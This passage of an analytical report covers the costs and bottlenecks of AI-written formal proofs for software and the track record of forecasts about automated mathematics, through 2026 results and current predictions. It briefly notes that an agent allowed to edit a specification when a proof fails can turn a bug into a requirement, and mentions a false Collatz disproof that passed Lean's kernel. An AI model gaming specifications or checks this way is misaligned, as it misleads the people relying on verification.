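His case looks like the stronger of the two for kernel bugs, and con-leche's release a month later strengthened it. The Collatz disproof is a mixed precedent. Gopinathan's diagnosis came three days after publication, not within 48 hours, but reviewers who looked at the proof could tell that it was a cheat.

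He is more likely to lose because of a misstated theorem. He concedes that his analysis of this point is thin, and some theorems depend on thousands of lines of definitions, so two days may not be enough to find the mistake.

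## What slows routine use once proofs are cheap to find?

Managers of verification projects used to estimate costs from experience, with very wide margins of error. In an example from *please measure verification burden*, a manager guesses that proving a program correct will take two to three postdoc-years, 12 to 18 times the two months it took to write, and the guess turns out to be wrong. AI agents' work is easier to measure because software can count every token. The few counts published so far suggest that finding the proof is no longer always the main expense.

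### What a proof costs now

Kaashoek and Zeldovich's surviving transcripts for the xv6 kernel record 174 billion tokens of input to Claude and 235 million tokens of output. The input is so large because an agent rereads its conversation at every step, and nearly all of it was cached. They paid less than $3,000 for subscriptions, plus rent for several cloud machines. The subscriptions cost about 45 cents for each of xv6's 6,657 lines, compared with $362 per line for seL4.

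The 45 cents doesn't include the researchers' own time. If both had worked full time for the 102 days, at an assumed $200,000 a year each, their time would have cost about $112,000, or $17 per line. That is probably too high, since at least Zeldovich had other projects. Even with this estimate, the total would be about a twentieth of seL4's cost per line, and most of it would be for the researchers' time.

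Subscription fees may also understate what the tokens would cost if paid for individually. The blogger niplav quotes prices for Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older, cheap model, of 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens. At those prices, with no discount for cached text, the xv6 tokens would have cost about $26,000. Stronger models usually cost more per token, so a team that paid by the token would depend heavily on that discount.

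Costs also vary a lot between AI systems. *Djinnlang* (2026) describes a language in which a person writes only the specification, and an AI system writes the code and the proof. The tests covered a Sudoku program, a compressor and a small virtual machine, specified in 317 lines in all. Claude Code took 21 hours and cost $1,026, while OpenAI's Codex took 33 minutes and cost about $47. For the first version of the compressor, Claude wrote 2,339 lines of proof and Codex wrote 206. Three programs are too few to rank the two systems, but the costs differ too much for anyone to quote a standard price for a proof yet.

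### Lines of proof per line of code

Older projects usually reported the ratio of proof to code. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a ratio of 8 for CompCert, higher than the roughly 5 for its early version. Anthropic's proofs that a program won't crash contain about 600,000 lines for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, according to OpenNET.

| Project | Lines of proof | For each |
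|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 23 | line of C |
| CompCert | 8 | line of the compiler |
| *Djinnlang* programs, first versions, Claude | 3.9 | line of code |
| *Djinnlang* programs, first versions, Codex | 2.8 | line of code |
| Anthropic's no-crash proofs | 33 | machine instruction |

The last ratio is not comparable with the others because the proof covers the whole process, including its start-up and the parts of the standard C library it uses, and has to follow every machine instruction. If one of those compiled programs tests a library with 400 lines of C, dividing the 600,000 lines of proof by 400 gives 1,500 lines of proof per line of C, far more than for seL4.

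The length of a proof is less of a problem than it used to be, since nobody has to write or read it. A long proof still takes tokens to produce, and a computer has to check it, possibly after every change.

### When the code changes

Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, interviewed 30 people who verify software and analysed 29 of the interviews. Twelve of the 29 interviewees raised proof maintenance as a problem. The general view was that verification suits "frozen" code. This conflicts with the study's finding that verification is easier if it starts early in a project, when the code is still changing most.

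Some proofs rightly break when a program's behavior changes. If a programmer changes the largest-number function to return the smallest number, the old invariant is false and someone has to replace it. A proof about machine code breaks even more easily, because recompiling a program after a small edit can move many of its instructions to new addresses.

Other proofs break even though nothing relevant has changed. An SMT solver searches through a huge number of possible steps, and a slightly different definition can send it into a search that never ends. Eight of the 29 interviewees complained of this instability. It was also part of the reason for creating Lean, according to a June 2026 talk by Lean's developers. De Moura had earlier created Z3, a widely used SMT solver that was very good at finding bugs, but its proofs about whole programs failed after minor edits.

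AI systems are well suited to repairing proofs because the old proof is a good starting point and the checker can confirm whether the repair worked. Two cases from the same talk are encouraging. Microsoft is rewriting its main cryptographic library, SymCrypt, in Rust and verifying it in Lean while engineers keep adding optimizations for particular processors. "We are verifying code faster than we can write it," says Son Ho, who works on the project. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the part of a smart-contract language that checks how programs use references to memory, with Claude handling the proof repair and routine cases. The work took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Neither case is a controlled test, but both suggest that the proof repairs that once took seL4's developers a person-year would now take much less work.

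However, a model can't resolve every failure alone. Suppose a programmer edits the largest-number function so that it returns 0 for an empty list. The old specification forbids empty lists, so the proof may still pass, but it doesn't cover the new behaviour. Someone has to decide whether the function is now required to return 0 or just happens to. If an agent may edit the specification whenever a proof fails, it can turn a bug into a requirement.

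Eight interviewees also mentioned problems caused by code outside the verified part. The division method from earlier assumes that b is greater than 0. If an unverified part of the program starts calling it with b equal to 0, the proof is still valid but no longer applies, and the verifier gives no warning. Making proofs easier to find helps because a team can then verify the callers too.

### Time and memory

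Sixteen of the 29 interviewees worried about the speed of automated verifiers. One said, "if it takes more than ten seconds, I get annoyed." Slow verifiers also delay AI agents. Claude ran for 2,153 hours on the xv6 project and spent a substantial part of that time waiting for Rocq. Checking a huge proof, such as the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, also takes a large machine. A team that changes its code twenty times a day can't repeat that kind of check after every change. It has to divide the proof so that a change to one function affects only the proofs that rely on that function's specification.

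Verification condition generators turn code and its specification into statements to prove. Dafny has one, and Lean has several, including Velvet. In the June talk, Lean's developers said that such generators had not scaled inside proof assistants, and that researchers had documented the same problem in Rocq.

Andres Erbsen of Google reduced the problem to a tiny example. A program reads a number b and copies it to a. It then doubles a and subtracts b from the result, repeating these two commands n times. Since a starts equal to b, each round leaves it at 2b − b = b. The theorem is that a ends up equal to the input and that the program does not change the memory. This is trivial for a person, but a generator has to work through the commands one by one.

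With Lean's ordinary tactic framework, the time grew faster than the length of the program. If each step has to process all the remaining commands, then for 1,000 rounds, which contain 2,000 commands, the generator processes about 2 million commands in total instead of 2,000. The developers' remedies include storing repeated expressions only once and reusing work from earlier steps, so this kind of repetition was probably much of the problem.

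The developers built a framework, SymM, whose running time grows in proportion to the length for up to 1,000 rounds. Velvet had been about three times slower than Dafny. After an intern moved it to SymM, it was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks and competitive on the other three. The developers call these results preliminary, and the benchmarks are far smaller than a browser. They also said that without SymM, something as large as Signal would be "too slow and painful" to verify. Five months later, Chaudhuri and colleagues published their 6.5 million lines of Lean proof about Signal's code, which shows that proofs on this scale are possible, at least for a company with plenty of computers.

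Better models can reduce the time spent checking proofs by writing shorter ones, as Codex did for the compressor, and by helping to build faster tools, such as Con-leche, the fast kernel that Claude wrote and verified. But a better model does not make an existing kernel faster, and if it only writes more proof, the kernel has more to check.

### Models of everything the program touches

A proof about a program needs a formal description of everything the program uses, including the processor, the operating system and any library it calls. Writing these descriptions takes a lot of work the first time, and an error in one can make the proof meaningless.

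*C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026) shows how much modeling even small programs need. It describes R2C2, a tool in which AI agents prove that a Rust translation behaves as the original C program allows. To evaluate it on 519 C programs, its developers first had to model 25 functions from the C library, 49 from Rust's and 29 operations built into the compiler's intermediate language. They also had to model Rust's resizable arrays, which R2C2 supports for seven basic element types. A program that calls any other library function needs a new model, and every such model becomes part of the trusted base.

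x86 processors are harder to model than RISC-V ones, as Leip's project showed. Kraken, a Lean model of 64-bit x86 processors, began after a hackathon in December 2025 and is for sequential programs that use common registers and memory. Some older languages are in a worse position. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of COBOL, which is still widely used but may have neither a mathematical definition of its commands nor the tools to reason about them.

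AI can write such models quickly, but no kernel can check that a model matches a physical chip. Developers have to compare the two on many inputs, or get an official model from the manufacturer or standards body. They mostly have to do this only once, since one model of RISC-V was enough for all 123 libraries in Anthropic's study. Progress could therefore be uneven, with a long wait for a model and then many proofs soon after.

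### Who writes and approves the specification?

Eleven interviewees told Brugger and colleagues that verification is feasible only when requirements are well defined, or that it is of limited use otherwise. One called getting the user's intent out of their head and into formal language "the bottleneck". Others said it is hard to choose a specification strong enough to be worth proving but weak enough to be provable.

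The sample was unusual in that 21 of the 30 participants worked in academia or the public sector and 17 developed tools they used, though 27 of the interviews covered projects in industry. The study is from October 2025, before agents did much of the proof work described in earlier sections, so its findings about the labour of writing proofs have dated quickly. For example, 19 participants said that verification takes a lot of expertise, and 12 named the proof itself as one of the hardest parts.

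The findings about specifications have held up better. In September 2026 Tolmach and Klaus wrote that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. They also consider a formal model useful before anyone proves a program correct, because developers can use it to generate tests or as a reference for the real program to match.

AI systems can draft specifications, but somebody who knows what the software is for still has to approve them. The trusted specifications and processor model for Signal run to about 26,000 lines. If an expert could review 100 lines an hour, one careful reading would take 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks. One interviewee found specifications harder to understand than code, so that rate may be optimistic. Better models could greatly reduce the work by shortening the specifications, explaining them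 and looking for mistakes, but people would still have to say what they intend the software to do.

Approval also has to come from people who may know nothing about formal methods. Fifteen interviewees found it hard to communicate with such colleagues. One recalled engineers refusing to accept automatically generated code because it looked horrible and no human would write it. A model could learn to write tidier code, but a team that has to maintain it may have other reasons to refuse.

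### Who pays?

Galois, a company that sells formal verification, says in *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* that so little software is verified because many projects would cost clients more than they are worth. The well-known successes seL4, CompCert and the cryptographic library HACL are misleading examples because they all had research funding. Brugger and colleagues found much the same in their interviews, where 22 of 29 interviewees named how critical the software is as a key criterion for deciding when to verify it.

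The benefits of securing open-source software are spread over millions of users, none of whom has much reason to pay for everyone else. In *patching all security relevant open source software*, niplav estimates a median cost of $1.9 billion to find and fix most vulnerabilities in this software. The 90% interval runs from $31 million to $168 billion, and a few very expensive scenarios raise the mean to about $140 billion. By comparison, Google once paid $600,000 for open-source fuzzing, and one EU programme spent roughly €340 million on open-source projects from 2018 to 2025.

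This estimate is for patches, not proofs, and it leaves out human supervisors and reviewers. As a very rough estimate for proofs, if 100 million lines of critical code cost as much per line as xv6 did, the subscriptions would come to about $45 million and the experts' time, on the earlier assumptions, to about $1.7 billion. Verification effort has tended to grow faster than program size, so large systems could cost much more per line, but few projects need a theorem as strong as the one for xv6. Most of the estimated cost is experts' time, so cheaper tokens would not reduce the total much unless the cost of that time also fell.

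Money may not be enough either, because many open-source projects depend on a few maintainers, who have to review each patch at human speed while watching for malicious ones. niplav also doubts that defenders can wait for prices to fall, since attackers will be able to use the same models.

There are still signs of demand. Amazon uses verified code in a service for analysing private data, and Google is building a tool for proving that "unsafe" Rust code is safe. The Monad blockchain (category.xyz) turned to verification because nobody can reverse a payment after a bug. RAND, a research organisation, is funding a trial of AI-assisted proofs on critical infrastructure. Galois' *High Voltage* describes the hope of cutting the work from person-years to person-days. These buyers and funders either face very expensive bugs or want to show that the method works, so their interest is weak evidence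 of demand for verifying ordinary business software.

Demand for verification could spread further as AI writes more code. Kleppmann would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. If proofs replaced much of that review, the savings could cover the cost of verification even where bugs cost fairly little. This depends on the specification being much quicker to check than the code. That was true of the *Djinnlang* programs that Claude wrote, where people had 317 lines of specification to review instead of about 1,000 lines of code in the first versions. Codex's first versions had only 335 lines of code, so reading the specification instead would have saved almost nothing.

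## What did forecasters expect, and what happened?

Researchers have predicted automated proof since they wrote the first programs that could find proofs. Most predictions made before 2005 were too optimistic, and most made after 2015 were too cautious.

### From ten years to no date at all

In a 1957 talk published in early 1958, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon presented four predictions that he and his colleague Allen Newell had made, as Conversable Economist recounts. Two of them were that within ten years a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" and a computer would be the world's chess champion. Neither happened in time. The best early candidate for the theorem came in 1996, when a program by William McCune proved that every Robbins algebra is a Boolean algebra, a problem that had been open since the 1930s. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry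 Kasparov in 1997. Both predictions therefore took about forty years to come true, though someone with a stricter standard for "important" might say that the theorem took nearly seventy.

The main evidence for the prediction was Logic Theorist, a program Simon and Newell had written with Cliff Shaw. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on formal logic. Another of Simon's examples was a program that could tell the letter O from the letter A. He warned his audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few".

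Not everyone was this hopeful. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources of many early predictions and found that later writers often exaggerate the hype. For example, they often quote Simon's 1960 statement that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but leave out his discussion of the jobs where people would keep an advantage. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% thought that human-level AI was more than 50 years away.

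Later predictions about proof were vaguer. In the 1970s Paul Cohen, who had won a Fields Medal for his work in logic, reportedly said that computers would one day replace mathematicians, but he gave no date, so nobody can score his prediction.

The anonymous QED Manifesto of 1994 proposed a computer system that would contain all important mathematical knowledge, with every proof checked by machine. The project faded after two workshops. In 2007 the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk said this was because few people were working on formalization and because formal proofs looked nothing like ordinary mathematics. Mathlib, the closest thing to such a system today, still lacks many of the definitions needed to state the Hodge conjecture.

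In 2003, Tony Hoare challenged researchers to build a verifying compiler, which would use automated reasoning to check that a program meets its specification before compiling it. Over the next few years, he and others planned an international project to do this in about fifteen years, which would have meant finishing in the early 2020s. By then, Dafny and similar tools could check programs against their specifications, but people still had to write most of the invariants, and hardly any ordinary software was verified.

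### Surveys, contests and bets

Since 2016, many forecasts have included dates or probabilities. That year, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would have an even chance of being able to do various tasks, three of which involved theorem proving or program synthesis.

| Task | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, given only a specification of a sorted list and some examples | About 2024 | Language models could write such code by 2021 |
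| Do as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates | About 2050 | Nearly 88% of PutnamBench solved by May 2026 |
| Routinely and autonomously prove theorems good enough for top journals, including choosing the theorems | About 2060 | Many major open problems solved in 2026, mostly ones that people had posed |

All three forecasts look too late, but none of the outcomes exactly matches the task that was forecast. The models had seen a lot of quicksort code in training, so they weren't working only from a specification and examples. PutnamBench consists of old problems and has no six-hour time limit. Nobody has shown that an AI system can routinely choose theorems worth proving.

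In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley started a forecasting contest with cash prizes. One question was about MATH, a set of competition problems with short final answers. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them. The forecasters' central estimate for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the actual figure was 50.3%. They had not expected models to pass 50% until 2025, and even that had seemed surprisingly fast to Steinhardt. He also paid a group of forecasters with a strong record about $2,500 for a separate forecast, and 50.3% was near the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. The new result came out on the day the question closed, so the error would have looked smaller a day earlier. In the contest's second year, the result for MATH fell within the forecasters' range.

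The International Mathematical Olympiad attracted more forecasts than any other event in this field. In November 2021, AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, looked for something to bet on. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at an Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem at any of them. Yudkowsky gave gold at least 16%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold level in July 2025, and Christiano later confirmed that the gold prediction had come true.

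Yudkowsky's forecast of 16% was better than Christiano's 8%, but only by a factor of two. Christiano had suggested in advance that a gold medal should therefore earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit. Without a gold medal, Christiano would have earned about an eighth of a bit, because he had put the chance of that outcome at 92%, only slightly above Yudkowsky's 84%. Some less prominent forecasters came closer. One commenter gave 30%, and a play-money market on the question stood at 58% before a trader who thought this absurdly high bet it down to 40%.

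Christiano's 4% forecast turned out right, partly because of how the hardest problem was defined. It was normally Problem 6, but Problem 3 counted instead if Problem 3 was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra, as happened in 2024. That year AlphaProof solved Problem 6, which only five contestants had managed, but not Problem 3. In 2025 no AI system solved Problem 6. The wording of the gold-medal forecasts mattered too. The challenge that Yudkowsky started from and a Metaculus question mentioned in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* both required an open-source system, and the two winning systems were not open-source. Traders in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* also argued about what counted as an AI built before the contest, and the market did not resolve until December.

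The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, asked 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-term questions) about the same event. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* tournament, superforecasters gave gold by July 2025 a 2.3% chance and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark and on two tests of general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, the experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%.

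### Dates for a superhuman mathematician

The boldest forecast about research mathematics has held up best. In 2019 Christian Szegedy, then at Google, predicted that within a decade a computer system would match or exceed the best human mathematicians at solving problems. In 2022 he moved the date up to 2026. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt gave AI only a 25% chance of writing a paper at the level of the best mathematicians by 2030, and bet a colleague against it, according to New Scientist (2026). A year later he wrote that he now expected to lose the bet.

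Later in 2025, after the Olympiad golds, Jacob Hilton argued in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* that AI could well become vastly superhuman at mathematics in the next 4 to 8 years. He defined this as an AI that could take any problem a human mathematician could solve in about ten years and return a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours. He reasoned that machines can check mathematical answers easily, that progress had already been extraordinarily fast, and that only two more ingredients seemed necessary, namely automatic generation of suitable problems and reliable translation into formal language. He left out the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, so an earlier arrival would be only weak evidence against his reasoning.

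A February 2025 scenario by the writer L Rudolf L went further. In it, sometime in 2025 or 2026, Google DeepMind uses a huge search through proof trees to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The scenario got the timing right, but it got the company wrong and probably the method too.

### The Riemann hypothesis

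Most forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a much longer wait. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asks when an AI will settle a Millennium Problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. Other Metaculus questions asked when anyone, human or machine, would settle the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the seven Millennium Problems.

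| Date of forecast | AI settles a Millennium Problem | Anyone settles the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | December 2033 | |
| July 2025 | July 2036 | April 2044 |
| November 2025 | June 2035 | December 2059 |
| June 2026 | December 2035 | |
| Mid-November 2026 | | About 2035 |

These are medians. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 39% chance to an AI solution before 2030. By June 2026, after the Olympiad golds, they gave only 26.5%. The groups were small, with 14 people at the first date and 17 at the last, so one or two new members could have moved the numbers a lot. The two 2025 dates for the Riemann hypothesis differ by 15 years, though they were recorded on the same site only a few months apart. They come from different groups answering different questions. The first date appears alongside casens's *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (2021)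 and had 65 forecasters, while the later one appears alongside isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) and had 21.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which puts a very tight limit on how much the number of primes below a given size can differ from a standard estimate. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of code and was released without a paper. The organizations behind Lean and Mathlib confirmed the proof the day after the announcement.

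In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. He had the idea of combining two methods that already worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced" him. The letter's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6, so the last stage of the work took only about six weeks.

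The Metaculus question remains unresolved under its own terms. Claude was not "operating independently", since a mathematician chose the approach, and no journal has published the proof. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of another Millennium Problem, did come with a paper, but the paper would also have to pass peer review at a journal. If the 2035 forecast is read as a prediction of what AI could do, rather than of what journals would publish, it was wrong by a wide margin.

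Some forecasts were closer. In clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance of an AI solution before July 2025, and there was none. In February 2026, traders in a tiny market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, gave a 20% chance that a human and an AI would prove it together, which is what happened. Claude did much worse: asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it said 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

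### How much has AI solved?

A single famous proof could be a fluke, or a problem that happened to suit machines. The rest of 2026 makes that unlikely.

In July, Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture, from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point in space to another. It says that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, the map can be reversed. As Fortune (2026) explains, the determinant of the new map is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points to the same place, so it can't be reversed. Anyone can check this with algebra. Mathematicians welcomed the result but wanted to know why the conjecture fails, which a counterexample doesn't explain.

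Soon afterwards, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) notes that each solution cost less than $2,000, but that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Without that number, readers can't tell whether OpenAI solved ten problems out of twelve or ten out of a thousand.

OpenAI did say how many problems its model had tried for its much larger release on October 6. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the total at about 4,000 open problems, with results reported on 372. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 (about 6% of all the problems it tried) and proved special cases of another 27%. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. By October 10, OpenAI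 had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

A success rate of 6% is very high for open problems, most of which people had tried and failed to solve. The result supports Szegedy's date, since no human mathematician could solve over 200 open problems in a year. It does not yet meet Hilton's definition, because the model failed on most of the problems and nobody knows how many of those a person could have solved in ten years.

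djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, avoided the problem of companies choosing what to announce by starting with a list of open problems, ranked by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. The count includes work by people with heavy AI assistance.

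An older estimate shows how unusual this is. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half of them were still open a century after someone proposed them. At that rate, the expected number of solutions among 100 problems in six months is

100 × (1 − 2^(−0.5/100)) ≈ 0.35

The actual number was about 90 times as high. AI Impacts took its conjectures from Wikipedia and warns of several biases, so the ratio is rough. But the same half-life implies about 21 solutions from 1992 through 2025, which is consistent with djbinder's history.

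Counterexamples made up 21% of the October results. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, they were about a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results from the past decade. These figures do not support some people's suspicion that AI systems mainly find counterexamples, which can be easier to search for than proofs.

### Why were the forecasts wrong?

Simon and Newell's error fits the usual explanation that they extrapolated from toy problems. Logic Theorist proved theorems that had short proofs. Because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, a program that finds short proofs by clever search may be far from finding long ones. Faster computers helped, but chess and theorem proving both took about four times as long as predicted.

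Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the field was embarrassed by the failure of its early promises. That may have made later researchers too cautious in their forecasts, but it can't explain why superforecasters, who mostly came from outside the field, were even more pessimistic.

In the 2022 tournament, the same forecasters who underestimated AI progress were too optimistic about clean hydrogen. They expected it to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram by 2024, and it cost $7.50. Their more recent errors about AI therefore came from something particular to AI, not just from general pessimism about technology.

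Part of the answer is scaling, the tendency of models to improve with more data and computing power. The jump on MATH in 2022 came from Minerva, a very large Google model trained on a great deal of mathematical text. It made many attempts at each problem and gave the most common answer. Google had not trained it against a proof checker. Forecasters also underestimated progress in reading comprehension, which has no exact checker.

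Training on checkable answers probably explains more of what happened later. Predictions made in January 2026 offer a partial test. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI progress, scored its predictions for the year in August. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of the predictions. Several systems had perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, including on the hardest problem, which the blog had given AI an 80% chance of solving by the end of the year. Logistics was roughly on track, and no AI system had organized a wedding. Mathematical answers are much easier to check than logistics, so we would expect this pattern if checkable rewards were driving progress. But ten predictions by one person are weak evidence, and AI companies also gave mathematics a lot of attention.

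The checker did not have to be formal. The gold-medal systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their 2025 Olympiad solutions in ordinary language. Hilton agreed with a commenter that those results probably did not depend on formal proofs, but thought numerical answers and reference solutions had remained important in training. So a forecaster in 2021 who looked only at the slow growth of formal mathematics would have missed much of the progress that followed.

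Another reason, which Christiano gave at the time, was that theorem proving had received little investment, so there was almost no trend to extrapolate. A forecast based on past progress in such a field assumes, often implicitly, that the field will stay small. That assumption failed once the largest AI companies decided that mathematics was a good way to train and show off their models.

The Metaculus dates are also partly based on old predictions. Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters don't update theirs, so their real expectation for the Riemann hypothesis was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. Forecasters have little reason to update predictions on questions that may take decades to resolve. But within a week of Alpöge's announcement, traders had raised the market's probability that someone would settle the P versus NP problem before 2028 from 5% to over 50%, which Mowshowitz considers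 an overreaction.

### Do forecasts about mathematics carry over to software?

The record of the mathematical forecasts should apply to formal verification to some extent, because the same models prove theorems about numbers and about programs. Hilton listed formal verification among the fields that superhuman mathematics might affect most. The quicksort forecast was off by about three years, in the same direction as the mathematical forecasts.

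The verifying compiler is a reason not to draw a stronger conclusion. With AI systems writing the invariants, something close to Hoare's tool now exists for small programs, a few years after the planned date. That delay is much shorter than the one for Simon and Newell's predictions. But Hoare wanted programmers to use the tool on ordinary software, and that hasn't happened yet.

Hoare had already made a similar mistake. In the mid-1990s he admitted that formal methods researchers, himself above all, had wrongly expected programmers to welcome their help. Large programs had mostly turned out reliable enough without proofs, and when they failed, the cause was usually poor requirements analysis or poor management. The forecast was wrong about what programmers needed, so a better theorem prover would not have made it come true.

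Failed attempts also matter less in mathematics. If a model tries 4,000 open problems and fully solves 6% of them, mathematicians gain over 200 new theorems and lose only some computing time. A software team has to verify the particular program it is about to release, and if the system fails on one essential function, success on a thousand functions elsewhere is little help. Experts had also agreed on a precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis for over a century, while most programs have no specification until somebody writes one.

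Since 2016, experts have usually overestimated how long AI would take to prove a given statement or write a small program to a given specification, so it makes sense to expect earlier dates than theirs. The record suggests a different correction for forecasts of how many companies will verify their code. The closest precedent is Hoare's forecast, where the delays came largely from people's habits, budgets and unclear requirements. Planned Obsolescence says it chose its milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also disproportionately easy for AI. Forecasts based on them can therefore make other advances seem closer than they are.

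## What is forecast now, and what are the forecasts worth?

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving forecast that three proofs would exist by the end of 2027, giving each a probability of more than 80%: a proof that the compilers clang and gcc are correct, a proof that Linux has no memory errors, and a proof, inside a major hardware company, that an entire chip is correct.

Kleppmann had made a broader prediction in December 2025, that AI systems would write proofs without expert guidance within "the next few years" and that formal verification would go mainstream "in the foreseeable future". He reasoned that verification was about to become vastly cheaper and that people would need it if they wanted to stop reviewing AI-written code. He suspected that the main obstacle would soon be cultural, because developers would have to realise that the tools had become practical. In support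 of his prediction, he also said he thought it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a checker, but less than eight months later Lean's kernel accepted Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

Ten traders in a play-money Manifold market on Kleppmann's prediction, *Will formal verification become "mainstream" before 2031?*, put the chance at 17%. But Keles (2026) wrote in November, in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, that AI had already made verification mainstream.

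| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving | A proof that clang and gcc are correct | End of 2027 | Over 80% |
| Irving | A proof that Linux has no memory errors | End of 2027 | Over 80% |
| Irving | A proof that an entire chip is correct, inside a major hardware company | End of 2027 | Over 80% |
| Kleppmann | AI writes proofs without expert guidance | "The next few years" | None given |
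| Kleppmann | Verification goes mainstream | "The foreseeable future" | "Likely" |
| Manifold traders | A verification language enters the top ten of the TIOBE index | Before 2031 | 17% |

Irving's three results aren't independent, since they all require AI provers to keep improving and somebody to pay for enormous proofs. If they were independent, an 80% chance of each would mean a 51% chance of all three. Because they share these requirements, the chance of getting all three and the chance of getting none are both probably higher than they would be if the results were independent.

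### What counts as success?

Keles and the Manifold traders could both be right, because they mean different things by "mainstream". Keles points to the number of new verification companies, Anthropic's proofs, and the leaders of well-known software companies now talking about the subject. The market resolves to "yes" only if a language made mainly for verification, such as Lean, Rocq or Dafny, reaches the top ten of the TIOBE index, which ranks programming languages largely by counting search-engine results.

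That is a poor test of Kleppmann's prediction. Anthropic's theorems are about compiled C programs, and the programmers who wrote those libraries don't need to use Rocq, so thousands more such proofs might not change the ranking. A verification feature in Python or Rust would count only once using it was standard practice in that language. Lean could also reach the top ten because of its popularity with mathematicians, without anyone verifying more software.

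Forecasts about verification can concern at least three events: a checker accepts a proof of some theorem about the software, people audit the specification and agree that it states what they need, or ordinary developers routinely keep proofs up to date as they change their code. An AI company with enough computing power could produce a proof by itself, but an audit takes experts' time, and routine use requires many organisations to change how they work.

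Irving expects AI to write part of the specifications, so his forecasts are mainly about whether proofs will exist, while Kleppmann's is about routine use. Much of the argument online also mixes the two. Tolmach and Klaus report that when Cherny described how Claude had formalized his company's toolkit, some readers concluded that verification now took only a prompt, and others that everyone involved was pretending.

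Even whether a proof exists depends on what it is supposed to cover. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, describe their proof as covering Signal's core cryptographic protections. But EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proof covers a small one-to-one messaging program built from Signal's library, not the whole library. Keles wants people to drop the phrase "formally verified software" and always name the properties they have proved. Irving's targets also can't be scored until someone specifies which properties must be proved.

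### Clang and gcc

A faulty compiler can introduce errors into a correct program. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* mentions a compilation error in an earlier version of Linux that could have let attackers gain extra privileges.

The gcc project had roughly 15 million lines of code in 2019, including compilers for several languages and support for dozens of processors. Clang and its underlying compiler framework, LLVM, also have millions of lines. At the ratio Dafny gives for CompCert, 8 lines of proof per line of compiler, all of gcc would need 120 million lines of proof, fewer than the 180 million in Anthropic's no-crash proofs. The real ratio would probably be higher because gcc, unlike CompCert, wasn't designed to be verified, but the length of the proof alone no longer makes the target infeasible.

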